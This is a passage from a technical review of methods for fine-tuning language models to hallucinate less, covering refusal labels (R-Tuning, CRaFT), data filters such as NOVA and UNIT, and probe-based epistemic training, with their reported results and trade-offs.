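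R-Tuning did not always make models better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues ranked each model's answers by confidence and measured average precision, which is higher when correct answers rank nearer the top. On ParaRel, a set of short questions about facts such as a person's citizenship, LLaMA 7B scored 93.3 with standard training and 93.6 with R-Tuning. On types of question left out of training, its score was 78.1 with standard training and 74.6 with R-Tuning, while the larger LLaMA 13B improved from 64.1 to 77.3.

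A variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong with a statement such as "It is impossible to know". After this training, LLaMA 7B answered 44% of the ParaRel questions and got 86% of those right. That is only about 38% of all questions, compared with 64% after standard training.

| LLaMA 7B on ParaRel | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 37.8% | 62.2% | – |
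| Standard fine-tuning | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
| R-Tuning-R | 37.9% | 6.2% | 55.9% |

R-Tuning-R removed most of the wrong answers but left the model with about as many correct answers as before fine-tuning, whereas standard training had raised that number by more than half. Results were similar for the 3- and 13-billion-parameter models. The base model may have known many of the answers gained through standard training but needed practice with the question format to produce them. When a single failed attempt turns into an "I don't know" label, the model never gets that practice.

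Zhang and colleagues also tested questions that nobody could answer, such as how long the fictitious "Leogoteo" lives in the wild. LLaMA 7B declined more than 97% of them after R-Tuning-R, compared with about 20% after standard training. But a model that declines everything would score 100% on this test. On MMLU, where every question has an answer, LLaMA 7B declined 90%. Becker and colleagues, who rewrite training data claim by claim, avoid this weakness by testing refusals on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

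### How developers have used refusal labels

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar procedure that Meta applied to its own models. The developers took snippets from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. Llama 3 then answered each question several times without the snippet. It also scored each answer for correctness, using the snippet as the reference, and for informativeness. If the answers to a question were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became the training response.

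Meta's method takes its snippets from documents, whereas GPT-3.5 writes KCA's passages from its own knowledge. It also tests the model more rigorously, with several open answers instead of three multiple-choice questions. Because it requires consistent failure, it doesn't count a fact as unknown when the model recalls it some of the time, and Gekhman and colleagues found such facts the most useful for training. But a false snippet can still make a correct answer look wrong. Meta acknowledges that pretraining data are not always correct, and it added a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

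Meta's account gives no results for this step alone. In later measurements, Llama models refused more often than some models with similar knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the test subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B refused 63% of PopQA questions and Qwen3-4B only 2%, while both answered about 16% correctly. These comparisons fit Meta's description, but the companies' training methods differ in many other ways.

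The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a related step. Microsoft sampled the model's answers to trivia questions and used supervised fine-tuning and DPO to train it to refuse questions it usually got wrong. As training went on, the model declined to answer more of the difficult factual questions in SimpleQA, and its score fell below the base model's. Microsoft accepted the lower score because it considered the new behaviour better for users. This result illustrates the conflict that Kalai and colleagues described between honest abstention and the way tests are scored. Even after this training, Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a made-up but plausible name.

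### Why refusal training goes too far

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it could have answered. It reports that training with refusal labels based only on correctness lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%.

Similar questions can receive opposite labels. Suppose a model answers "Chicago" when asked which city Chicago O'Hare airport is in, and also when asked about Chicago Rockford airport, which is in Rockford. The training data will then contain "Chicago" for O'Hare and "I don't know" for Rockford. The model represents the two questions in almost the same way, so learning to decline one makes it more likely to decline the other. Zhu and colleagues call this a static conflict. It resembles the interference in which learning a new fact about Bergadena changes the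 model's answer about Milan, except that here a refusal spreads to the other question.

The other reason, which they call a dynamic conflict, is that the labels go out of date. During training, the model may become able to answer a question it failed beforehand, but the label remains "I don't know". To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on MMLU. Among the questions where it had given the correct option a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%. The share of outdated labels is probably smaller, because a higher probability doesn't always produce a correct answer. R-Tuning-R's failure to answer more questions correctly than the base model fits this explanation well.

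Their remedy, CRaFT, samples ten answers to each open question and measures how many are correct and how similar they are to one another. It measures correctness again after the brief training run. CRaFT discards failed questions on which the model has improved. Of the rest, it labels only those with the most varied answers "I don't know". Among the questions that keep their original answers, it prefers those on which the model is most certain.

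To compare models that refuse different numbers of questions, Zhu and colleagues introduced the Truthful Helpfulness Score. If a model answers shares $P_c$ of all questions correctly and $P_w$ wrongly before training, and $P_c'$ and $P_w'$ afterwards, the score simplifies to

$$\text{THS} = P_c' - P_w'\,\frac{P_c}{P_w}.$$

A model that refuses half the questions at random halves both shares and scores zero, so a positive score means the model does better than random refusal. KCA's refusal training scores about 15 for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA and only about 1 for Llama 2 13B on WizardLMEval.

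The table compares CRaFT with labels based only on correctness. Each cell gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, followed by the score for the trained models.

| Model and test | Before training | Correctness only | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 (19.7) | 38.5 / 12.9 (23.3) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 (18.8) | 43.5 / 10.9 (21.5) |
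| Llama 3 8B Instruct, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 (20.4) | 53.3 / 9.6 (34.0) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 (−0.1) | 19.0 / 27.5 (0.4) |

CRaFT had the higher score in all eight of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, but in seven of them it gave fewer correct answers. On MMLU, Llama 3's refusals rose from about 15% to 37%. With CRaFT, the model is therefore better at choosing which questions to refuse, but it does not refuse less often. The training mix may partly explain the refusals, since both methods used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer.

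The skill also transferred poorly to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that the models had not trained on. There, Llama 3's refusals after CRaFT were hardly better than random. Prompting the original model to say "I don't know" when unsure scored 5.0 without any training. *KARL* (2026) addresses the outdated labels more directly by estimating what the model knows from its latest answers throughout reinforcement learning.

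Better labels may still miss errors that resemble knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on what a model has stored about a subject from those that do not. Naming Berlin as Meitner's birthplace because she worked there would be an example of the first kind. After training on 1,000 refusals for the second kind, a Llama model refused 82% of new questions that produced such errors, but only 28% of those that produced the first kind. Training on refusals for the first kind raised that figure to only 33%, apparently because these errors share no pattern in the model's hidden states from which it could learn when to refuse.

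## NOVA and UNIT: filtering instruction data by the model's consistency and confidence

KCA needs another model to write its exams, and an exam covers only a few of the facts in a training response. Two other methods instead use the base model's own output to estimate how familiar it is with the training data. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced NOVA, which samples several answers to each instruction and checks whether they agree with one another and with the training response. It then keeps or discards the whole example. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduced UNIT, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the training response and can remove a single claim.

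### How NOVA scores familiarity

NOVA draws ten answers to each instruction from the base model. Internal Consistency Probing (ICP) then measures how much these answers differ. For each answer, it takes the hidden state of the last token in the model's last layer, a vector that roughly summarizes the answer's meaning. It treats the ten vectors as draws from a Gaussian distribution and computes the distribution's entropy, which is higher when the vectors are more spread out:

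$$F_{\text{ins}}(q) = \tfrac12 \log\det\Sigma + \tfrac d2(\log 2\pi + 1) = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\lambda_i + G .$$

Here $q$ is the instruction, $d$ is the number of dimensions, $G$ is a constant and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the variance along each main direction.

Consistent answers could still disagree with the training response $r$, so NOVA also uses Semantic Equivalence Identification (SEI). A small natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other. The NLI model then compares the training response with every answer, and NOVA assigns the response to the cluster in which the largest share of answers match it. The score is that cluster's share of all $K$ answers, and NOVA divides it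 by the entropy:

$$F_{\text{res}}(r) = \frac{k_{\text{target}}}{K}, \qquad F_{\text{familiarity}}(q,r) = \frac{F_{\text{res}}(r)}{F_{\text{ins}}(q)} .$$

The table gives two invented examples with two-dimensional hidden states. Both eigenvalues are 0.5 for the first question and 2 for the second.

| Question and training response | Sampled answers | $F_{\text{res}}$ | $F_{\text{ins}}$ | Familiarity |
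|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Lise Meitner born? Vienna. | Vienna 9, Berlin 1 | 0.9 | 2.14 | 0.42 |
| Where is Lise Meitner buried? Bramley. | Vienna 4, Cambridge 3, Bramley 2, Berlin 1 | 0.2 | 3.53 | 0.06 |

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but ten vectors can vary in at most nine directions. The other eigenvalues are zero and have no logarithm, so the calculation needs a correction such as a small added constant. The entropy can also be negative, and dividing by a negative entropy would reverse the ranking. Si and colleagues print the final sum without the logarithm. This avoids both problems, but the sum no longer equals the entropy, so the published equations leave the exact score unclear.

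SEI also suits short answers better than long ones, because two biographies with thirty claims each will rarely imply each other, even if the model knows most of the facts in both. Si and colleagues' examples from Alpaca fit this pattern. The example with the highest familiarity asks for the opposite of "assured" and has the response "Doubtful." The one with the lowest asks for five songs for a summer party. So the score partly ranks instructions by how few good answers they allow.

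### What the quality model adds

A model trained only on the most familiar examples follows instructions poorly, so NOVA adds a quality score. The score comes from a small model trained on 3,751 Alpaca examples that language experts had revised, with the amount of revision as the measure of quality. NOVA ranks every example by familiarity and by quality, averages the two ranks, and keeps the top 5%, 10% or 15%.

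Si and colleagues tested NOVA on Alpaca and on Alpaca-GPT4, a version with responses written by GPT-4. Each has about 52,000 examples, so 5% is about 2,600. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B trained on Alpaca-GPT4. IFD and Nuggets are filters that choose useful examples without trying to avoid unfamiliar facts. LongFact asks for long descriptions of objects and concepts, and its column gives the share of claims that are supported. MT-Bench has 80 varied questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers.

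| Training | Biographies (FActScore) | Claims per biography | LongFact | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9% | 32.0 | 82.6% | 64.3 |
| All examples, then FLAME's factuality pairs | 46.3% | 27.6 | 85.7% | 56.2 |
| 5% chosen by IFD | 46.7% | 39.2 | 82.0% | 65.0 |
| 5% chosen by Nuggets | 47.2% | 42.3 | 84.7% | 66.2 |
| 5% chosen by NOVA | 50.5% | 33.8 | 87.7% | 64.6 |

NOVA had the highest factuality and kept the model's ability to follow instructions, whereas FLAME's preference training reduced that ability. But IFD and Nuggets achieved more than half of NOVA's gain on biographies without measuring familiarity. Nuggets' model also made more supported claims per biography than NOVA's, although a smaller share of its claims were supported. Multiplying the average score by the average number of claims gives about 20 supported and 22 unsupported claims per biography for Nuggets,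 and about 17 of each for NOVA.

Removing parts of NOVA separates the effects of familiarity and quality.

| Examples chosen by | Biographies (FActScore) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, all examples | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Quality only | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Familiarity only | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| Quality and SEI | 47.6% | 64.1 |
| Quality and ICP | 48.3% | 63.8 |
| Quality, ICP and SEI | 50.5% | 64.6 |

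The familiarity scores account for most of the improvement. Adding them to the quality model raised factuality by 6.8 points with the same number of examples. The quality model mainly helps preserve instruction following, and using it lowers factuality by 5.1 points compared with filtering by familiarity alone. Some of the 55.6% may come from brevity, since a model trained on responses like "Doubtful." may write short biographies. The ablation results do not include the number of claims each model made.

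Si and colleagues did not train on a random 5% of the data, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from less training. NOVA's score on biographies fell as more data was kept, to 48.1% with 10% of the examples and 46.9% with 15%. This could be because the additional examples were less familiar to the model, but IFD and Nuggets also did worse with more data.

A test with the sampling temperature set to zero is better evidence that agreement among the samples matters. At zero, all ten answers are identical, so their agreement carries no information. In this test, factuality was 43.6%, almost the same as with the quality model alone.

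The method also improved factuality on biographies for other models. Llama 3 70B rose from 53.7% to 60.9%. With the original Alpaca data, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model rose from 40.3% to 49.1%, and the first-generation Llama model of the same size rose from 38.6% to 43.6%.

The most familiar examples may not be the best ones to keep. Gekhman and colleagues got better results from facts the model recalled only sometimes than from facts it always recalled, but NOVA gives its highest scores to facts the model always recalls. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) treats disagreement among the model's plausible answers as a sign of useful training data, though very high disagreement may mean the question is beyond the model's knowledge. *Does This Look Familiar to You?* (2025) reports that models trained on less familiar data generalized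 better across a range of tasks. That result concerns task performance, so it does not contradict NOVA's results on hallucination, but it suggests that a familiarity filter may discard examples with other benefits.

### Claim-conditioned probability

UNIT scores individual claims with claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues developed to find errors in a model's own answers (*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, 2024). A word's ordinary probability is a poor measure of uncertainty about a fact because it can be low for three reasons. Probability may be split between kinds of fact that could come next, such as a graduation year or a field of study, or between wordings of the same fact. It may also be split between conflicting versions of the fact itself, which is the only kind of uncertainty that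 matters here.

To isolate this doubt, CCP takes the most probable alternatives to each word and puts each one in the word's place. An NLI model then compares the new text with the original. If the new text implies the original, the alternative has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative states a different fact of the same kind. CCP ignores all other alternatives, since they would begin a different kind of claim. For a word $x_j$ with alternatives $x_j^k$,

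$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k:\,\text{same meaning}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k:\,\text{same meaning or contradiction}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})},$$

where $x_{<j}$ is the text before the word. The uncertainty of a whole claim $C$ is

$$U(C) = 1 - \prod_{j\in C}\text{CCP}(x_j) .$$

Function words such as "the" count as certain.

Suppose that after "Lise Meitner was born in", the model assigns 45% to "Vienna", 5% to the German name "Wien", 10% to "Berlin", 5% to "Prague" and 35% to dates. To score the claim that she was born in Vienna, CCP adds the probabilities of "Vienna" and "Wien" and divides by the total for the four place names, which gives 0.50/0.65, or 0.77. If the other words are certain, the claim's uncertainty is 0.23. For the sentence about Meitner's grave, suppose the model assigns 4% to "Bramley", 76% to other places and 20% to words that begin another kind of claim. CCP is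 then 0.04/0.80, or 0.05, and the claim's uncertainty is 0.95.

CCP only partly removes the effect of wording. It compares alternatives one word at a time, so it can miss a paraphrase that rewords the whole sentence. It also multiplies the words' scores, so a claim with five content words at 0.95 each has an uncertainty of 0.23, the same as the Vienna claim with its single doubtful word. Becker and colleagues criticize CCP for being sensitive to phrasing and position.

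Position matters because the model reads each word after reading all the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of a calculation in which $a = 2+2$ and $b = a+1$. If the text wrongly gives $a$ as 3, CCP may be low there but high for the next step, $b = 4$, which follows from the error. Similarly, if a response names Bramley twice, the name may look doubtful at the first mention and certain at the second.

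### Cutting the uncertain claims

UNITcut, the version of UNIT that removes claims, splits each training response into claims and calculates an uncertainty score for each. It marks as uncertain the claims that score above the 75th percentile for the whole dataset, and GPT-4o writes a new response from the rest. The original response stays unchanged if no claims are marked, and an apology replaces it if all of them are.

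This threshold is a percentile within each dataset, so it marks a quarter of the claims as uncertain however much the model knows, and does not show which ones it knows. Wu and colleagues used two collections of human-written answers, LFRQA, with 14,016 requests for information, and LIMA, with 1,022 varied examples. They scored only the 171 LIMA examples that ask for information. Under the cutoff calculated from LIMA, between 35% and 50% of LFRQA's claims would count as uncertain.

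They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B for three epochs on the original or edited data. To measure informativeness, they had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from a model trained only on LIMA, and told it to ignore correctness. A score of 50 means the two models did equally well. The table shows results for the original data, then for UNITcut.

| Base model and data | Factuality, biographies | Factuality, WildHalu | Informativeness, biographies | Informativeness, WildHalu |
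|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LFRQA | 50.2% → 70.5% | 73.8% → 88.9% | 15.6 → 10.0 | 18.8 → 10.5 |
| Llama, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8% → 64.3% | 73.0% → 86.1% | 26.3 → 12.8 | 27.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen, LFRQA | 49.6% → 54.4% | 80.6% → 83.1% | 47.5 → 39.7 | 39.9 → 45.2 |
| Qwen, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6% → 49.9% | 79.8% → 83.0% | 36.3 → 44.7 | 44.9 → 39.0 |

Wu and colleagues also trained on 10%, 40% and 70% of LFRQA. Factuality rose in all 32 comparisons, by an average of 11.3 points on biographies and 6.4 on WildHalu. Informativeness fell in every comparison for Llama but rose in 11 of 16 for Qwen.

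If unfamiliar claims cause the errors, removing them should help more when the dataset contains more of them. Llama's results on biographies fit this prediction: with LFRQA as the only data, the gain rose from 3.2 points with 10% of the dataset to 20.4 with all of it. But Qwen's gain fell from 14.3 points to 4.9.

The comparison also lacks a control in which GPT-4o removes a random quarter of the claims. UNITcut shortens the responses and replaces some human writing with GPT-4o's, and either change could affect hallucination. Brevity probably does not explain the whole effect, because in Becker and colleagues' later comparison UNITcut raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 45.1% while barely reducing their number.

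### Flagging uncertain claims instead of cutting them

To avoid losing useful details, Wu and colleagues also tried UNITref, which keeps the original response and adds a "reflection" listing up to ten uncertain claims. If there are more than ten, the reflection instead expresses doubt about most of the response, and if there are none, it expresses confidence. The training response about Meitner would still state that she is buried in Bramley, but the reflection would list that claim as uncertain.

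The answers themselves showed no statistically significant change in factuality or informativeness. UNITref still trains the model to state the unfamiliar facts, so any benefit has to come from the flags. Wu and colleagues measured the flags with balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates, the share of claims deserving a flag that get one and the share of all other claims that are left unflagged. Random flags score 50%.

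The models partly learned to flag claims with high CCP uncertainty, reaching a balanced accuracy of 57% to 72%. They were much worse at flagging false claims, where their balanced accuracy was 50% to 55%. For example, a model that flags 25% of its false claims and 17% of its true ones scores 54%. A reader who checked only the flagged claims would miss most of the errors.

CCP is a weak guide to truth, so better training would not solve this problem. Wu and colleagues calculated CCP for every claim in the models' answers and looked for the cutoff that best separated true claims from false ones. Even with the best cutoff, balanced accuracy was between 57% and 66%. At 65%, a cutoff with equal error rates for true and false claims misses 35% of the false claims and flags 35% of the true ones. This matters less for UNITcut, which is meant to remove claims the model doesn't know, but Wu and colleagues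 did not check its labels against a direct test of knowledge such as SliCK.

### Errors that look like knowledge

Both methods can treat a model's false belief as knowledge. Suppose all ten sampled answers place Meitner's grave in Vienna. If the training response correctly names Bramley, NOVA ranks it low because it matches none of them. If the response names Vienna, it gets the highest possible match score, and the error is likely to stay in the training data. UNITcut would probably make the same mistake, since the model gives "Vienna" a high probability and "Bramley" a low one.

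Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors of this kind. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's most likely answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

They also tested how well several methods separated wrong answers from correct ones, using AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy, which clusters sampled answers much as SEI does, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states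 did better, but they also lost accuracy on these errors.

Responses that repeat the model's own false beliefs are the harmful case for a training filter. Neither Si and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report how many false claims their filters keep. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Training responses from another model may therefore rarely repeat the base model's false beliefs, except for popular myths such as the one about Einstein.

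A model can also give a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that three models had answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the text around each question. Between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the new prompt. Even instructions to be accurate had this effect. Mistral 7B first placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when told to give factual replies. A filter's result for the same fact could therefore change with the prompt. The model's confidence does not always reveal these errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they know the right one.

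### Choosing how much to remove

UNITcut removes a fixed share of the claims, but a medical assistant may need a stricter standard than a brainstorming tool. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to follow a factuality target in the prompt, such as 80% or 100%.

The researchers asked Mistral 7B Instruct to write a biography of each of 500 people, and GPT-4 split the biographies into claims. Mistral then judged whether each claim was true or false, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. They removed the claims with the lowest confidence one at a time until the share supported by Wikipedia reached a target, which they varied from 10% to 100%. For each target, GPT-4 combined the remaining claims into a new biography.

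Suppose a biography of Meitner makes five claims, with the model's confidence in brackets: she was a physicist (0.99), was born in Vienna (0.95), worked with Otto Hahn (0.93), won the Nobel Prize in 1944 (0.80) and explained fission with Otto Frisch (0.70). All but the Nobel Prize claim are true, so the biography already meets an 80% factuality target. For a 90% target, the procedure first removes the true claim about Frisch, because the model is less confident in it than in the false one. This lowers factuality to 75%. The procedure then removes the Nobel Prize claim, which raises factuality to 100%.

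This produced 3,302 training and 396 development examples. The table shows how often biographies of new people met the target.

| Target | Original model, no target in prompt | Original model, target in prompt | Trained model, target in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Stating a target did not help the original model meet it. Training helped, but the trained model still missed each target more than three quarters of the time. Control is also uneven across targets. Any biography that meets the 100% target also meets the 80% one, so a user who wants 80% would do better to ask for 100%. The strictest training examples had the most claims removed, so the model may have learned to write very little when asked for complete accuracy.

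Gong and colleagues also plotted factuality against the number of claims at each target. The trained model made fewer claims as its factuality rose, but it generally made more than the original model at the same level of factuality. The advantage was small, and they tested only one model on one task.

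## Epistemic training: the model's own judgment against outside documents as the filter

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) made two comparisons that were missing from the tests of NOVA and UNIT. They compared the internal check with random removal of the same amount of text, and with an external check of the same text. They took training text from reference documents and from the model's own answers, and filtered it either against an outside document or with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. Training on the model's own answers filtered with the probe, which they call epistemic training, produced the most factual models.

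### How the training texts were made

The experiments used three assistants with about 7 billion parameters each: Mistral 7B Instruct, Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B. All three were already instruction-tuned, so the results concern further fine-tuning of an assistant, not of a base model. The tasks were to write biographies, summarize the plots of books and films, and explain medical terms. The reference text came from Wikipedia. The biographies covered 7,207 people for training and 932 for testing. For the generated text, each model wrote ten answers to every training prompt.

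Sentences in plot summaries often depend on earlier ones, so Mistral next rewrote each sentence to make sense on its own and then split it into claims.

The external filter is MiniCheck, a verifier with 770 million parameters that Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024). It estimates the probability that a document supports a claim. Newman and colleagues kept claims that scored above 50%. A rejected claim may contradict the document or not appear in it.

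MiniCheck was trained on 35,000 examples, 14,000 of which GPT-4 helped to create. For some of these, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support a claim only in combination. If the claim is that Lise Meitner was Otto Frisch's aunt, one sentence might name his mother as Auguste Meitner and the other might say that Auguste was Lise's sister. A document supports the claim only if it contains both sentences. On a benchmark of about 13,000 claims, MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% and cost $0.24 to run, compared with 75.3% and $107 for GPT-4. On human-labelled claims from biographies, Newman and colleagues measured an accuracy of 83.1% for MiniCheck and 84.3% for GPT-4o.

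The internal filter is a logistic regression. The model reads the prompt followed by a single claim, and the probe takes the hidden state $h$ of the last token at layer 15, near the middle of the network. It then calculates

$$p(\text{supported}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}},$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each dimension of $h$. The probe accepts a claim if $w\cdot h$ is positive, which makes $p$ greater than one half. To find the weights, the researchers set aside another 250 people, had MiniCheck label claims about them, and fitted the probe to those labels. Each combination of model, domain and text source had its own probe.

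The probe usually rejected more claims than MiniCheck, which would have made its training texts shorter, so the researchers gave every version of a training text the same number of claims. Suppose the reference text on Meitner has 20 claims, of which the probe accepts 9, and a generated biography has 15, of which MiniCheck accepts 11 and the probe 6. Every version then has six claims. The probe's versions use the six claims with the highest $p$, MiniCheck's version uses the six with the highest MiniCheck scores, and the reference version without a probe uses the first six in the article. A control version uses six claims chosen at random from the generated biography.

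Finally, Llama 3 8B Instruct merged the remaining claims into a paragraph. If none were left, the training response was a refusal. The pipeline introduced some errors of its own. When the researchers ran it on the test subjects with the external filter, 94.4% of the claims in Mistral's finished texts and 92.7% of those in Llama 2's were supported, whereas a perfect pipeline would have reached 100%.

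### Factuality in three domains

MiniCheck also graded the trained models' answers. The table gives the average percentage of claims that it found supported, over three training runs.

| Model and domain | Before training | Reference text | Reference text, probe | Generated, random | Generated, MiniCheck | Generated, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
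| Gemma, biographies | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 31.6 | 32.9 | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Mistral, plots | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Gemma, plots | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2, plots | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Mistral, medical | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Gemma, medical | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
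| Llama 2, medical | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

On generated text, the probe scored higher than MiniCheck in all nine comparisons, but by only about 5 points on average. MiniCheck beat random selection by an average of about 15 points, so using a filter mattered much more than the choice of filter. For Llama 2 on plots, the two filters' scores differed by 0.1 points, well within the variation between training runs.

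Reference text did poorly even though its claims were true. Training on randomly selected claims from the model's own answers gave higher factuality than training on reference text in six of the nine comparisons. Similarly, FLAME's pilot found that training on retrieval-assisted biographies made a worse model than training on unassisted ones. But the nine comparisons are not quite fair to reference text. Each subject had one reference text and ten generated ones, and the researchers trained on reference text for ten times as many steps, so the models saw each reference text many more times than any generated text. Gekhman and colleagues had found that unknown facts are most harmful during long, repeated training.

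The results on reference text are stronger evidence that familiarity matters. The probe raised factuality in all eight available comparisons, by an average of 12 points, with the same number of claims in each training text. Every claim in both versions came from Wikipedia, so removing falsehoods cannot explain the improvement.

### Shorter answers and more refusals

The trained models generated far fewer claims. Mistral's biographies averaged 63.1 claims before training and 10.5 after epistemic training. The next table estimates how many correct claims remained by multiplying average factuality by the average number of claims.

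| Mistral, biographies | Claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported | Refused | Supported claims per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1 | 18.7 | 44.4 | 1.2% | 18.5 |
| Reference text | 10.1 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 26.9% | 4.1 |
| Generated, random | 12.5 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 28.5% | 4.8 |
| Generated, MiniCheck | 11.2 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 27.6% | 5.6 |
| Generated, probe | 10.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 29.3% | 5.7 |

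Epistemic training removed about 42 unsupported claims from each biography, but it also cut the number of supported claims from about 19 to 8 per answer, or to fewer than 6 per question if refusals count as zero. The published factuality scores appear to leave refusals out, because Mistral scored 76.6% on biographies after epistemic training and could not have scored above 70.7% if refusals had counted as zero.

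For this model, the probe led to fewer errors than MiniCheck, with about the same number of supported claims. Much of the improvement over the original model comes from shorter answers and refusals. On biographies, random selection alone raised Mistral's factuality by 24 points, about half of the total gain of 47. It also accounts for about half of Gemma's gain and about a third of Llama 2's. Asking the original model for a short answer might achieve some of this improvement without training, but the experiments did not test this.

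The high refusal rates may come from the length control. Mistral refused 26.9% of biographies even after training on reference text, which always has supported claims. If one version had no claims left about a person, the shared limit would be zero, and every version would become a refusal. The probe would then have helped determine which examples in the other training sets became refusals, so it may also have contributed to those sets' factuality.

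Two annotators rated the detail of 100 biographies that Mistral wrote after epistemic training, ignoring whether they were true. Only 37% received the top rating, for a solid, detailed response. One biography with the lowest rating stated that the physicist Gregor Wentzel "was born and is known for his work", which a verifier would count as supported. Becker and colleagues later tried an internal check on given answers (Recall Rewrite) and an external check on generated ones. They also found that stricter filtering raised factuality but reduced the number of supported claims.

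### Why less accurate training text gave a more accurate model

The training sets filtered with MiniCheck are 100% factual by definition, because MiniCheck also does the scoring. In the sets filtered with the probe, between 63.5% and 85.6% of the claims were supported. The true difference is probably smaller, because MiniCheck sometimes rejects true claims. Still, the models trained on the probe-filtered sets made fewer unsupported claims after training, even though their training data contained more of them.

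Newman and colleagues explain this by familiarity. MiniCheck keeps any true claim in the model's answer, including a lucky guess about where Meitner is buried, and training rewards the guess. A probe that can detect guessing would reject the claim.

If this is right, the probe should help most with obscure subjects, where models guess most. The researchers estimated familiarity by counting how often each subject appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. For Mistral's biographies, the probe led MiniCheck by 19.0 points among the rarest quarter of people and by 6.5 points among the most common quarter. But its lead averages about 15 points across the four quarters, twice the 7.1 points in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures. The pattern does not hold for medical terms, where the probe's lead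 for Mistral was 10.4 points for the rarest quarter and 10.9 for the most common.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* suggests why a probe might work better on obscure subjects. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token distinguished correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.93 when the errors were unrelated to anything the model had stored about the subject, but only 0.69 when they drew on stored associations. For the least popular subjects, 94% of the model's answers were unrelated errors and 1% were errors that drew on associations. For the most popular, the shares were 34% and 14%. A probe should therefore catch most errors about obscure people but miss more of those about famous ones. These tests used short completions, so the figures may differ for paragraphs.

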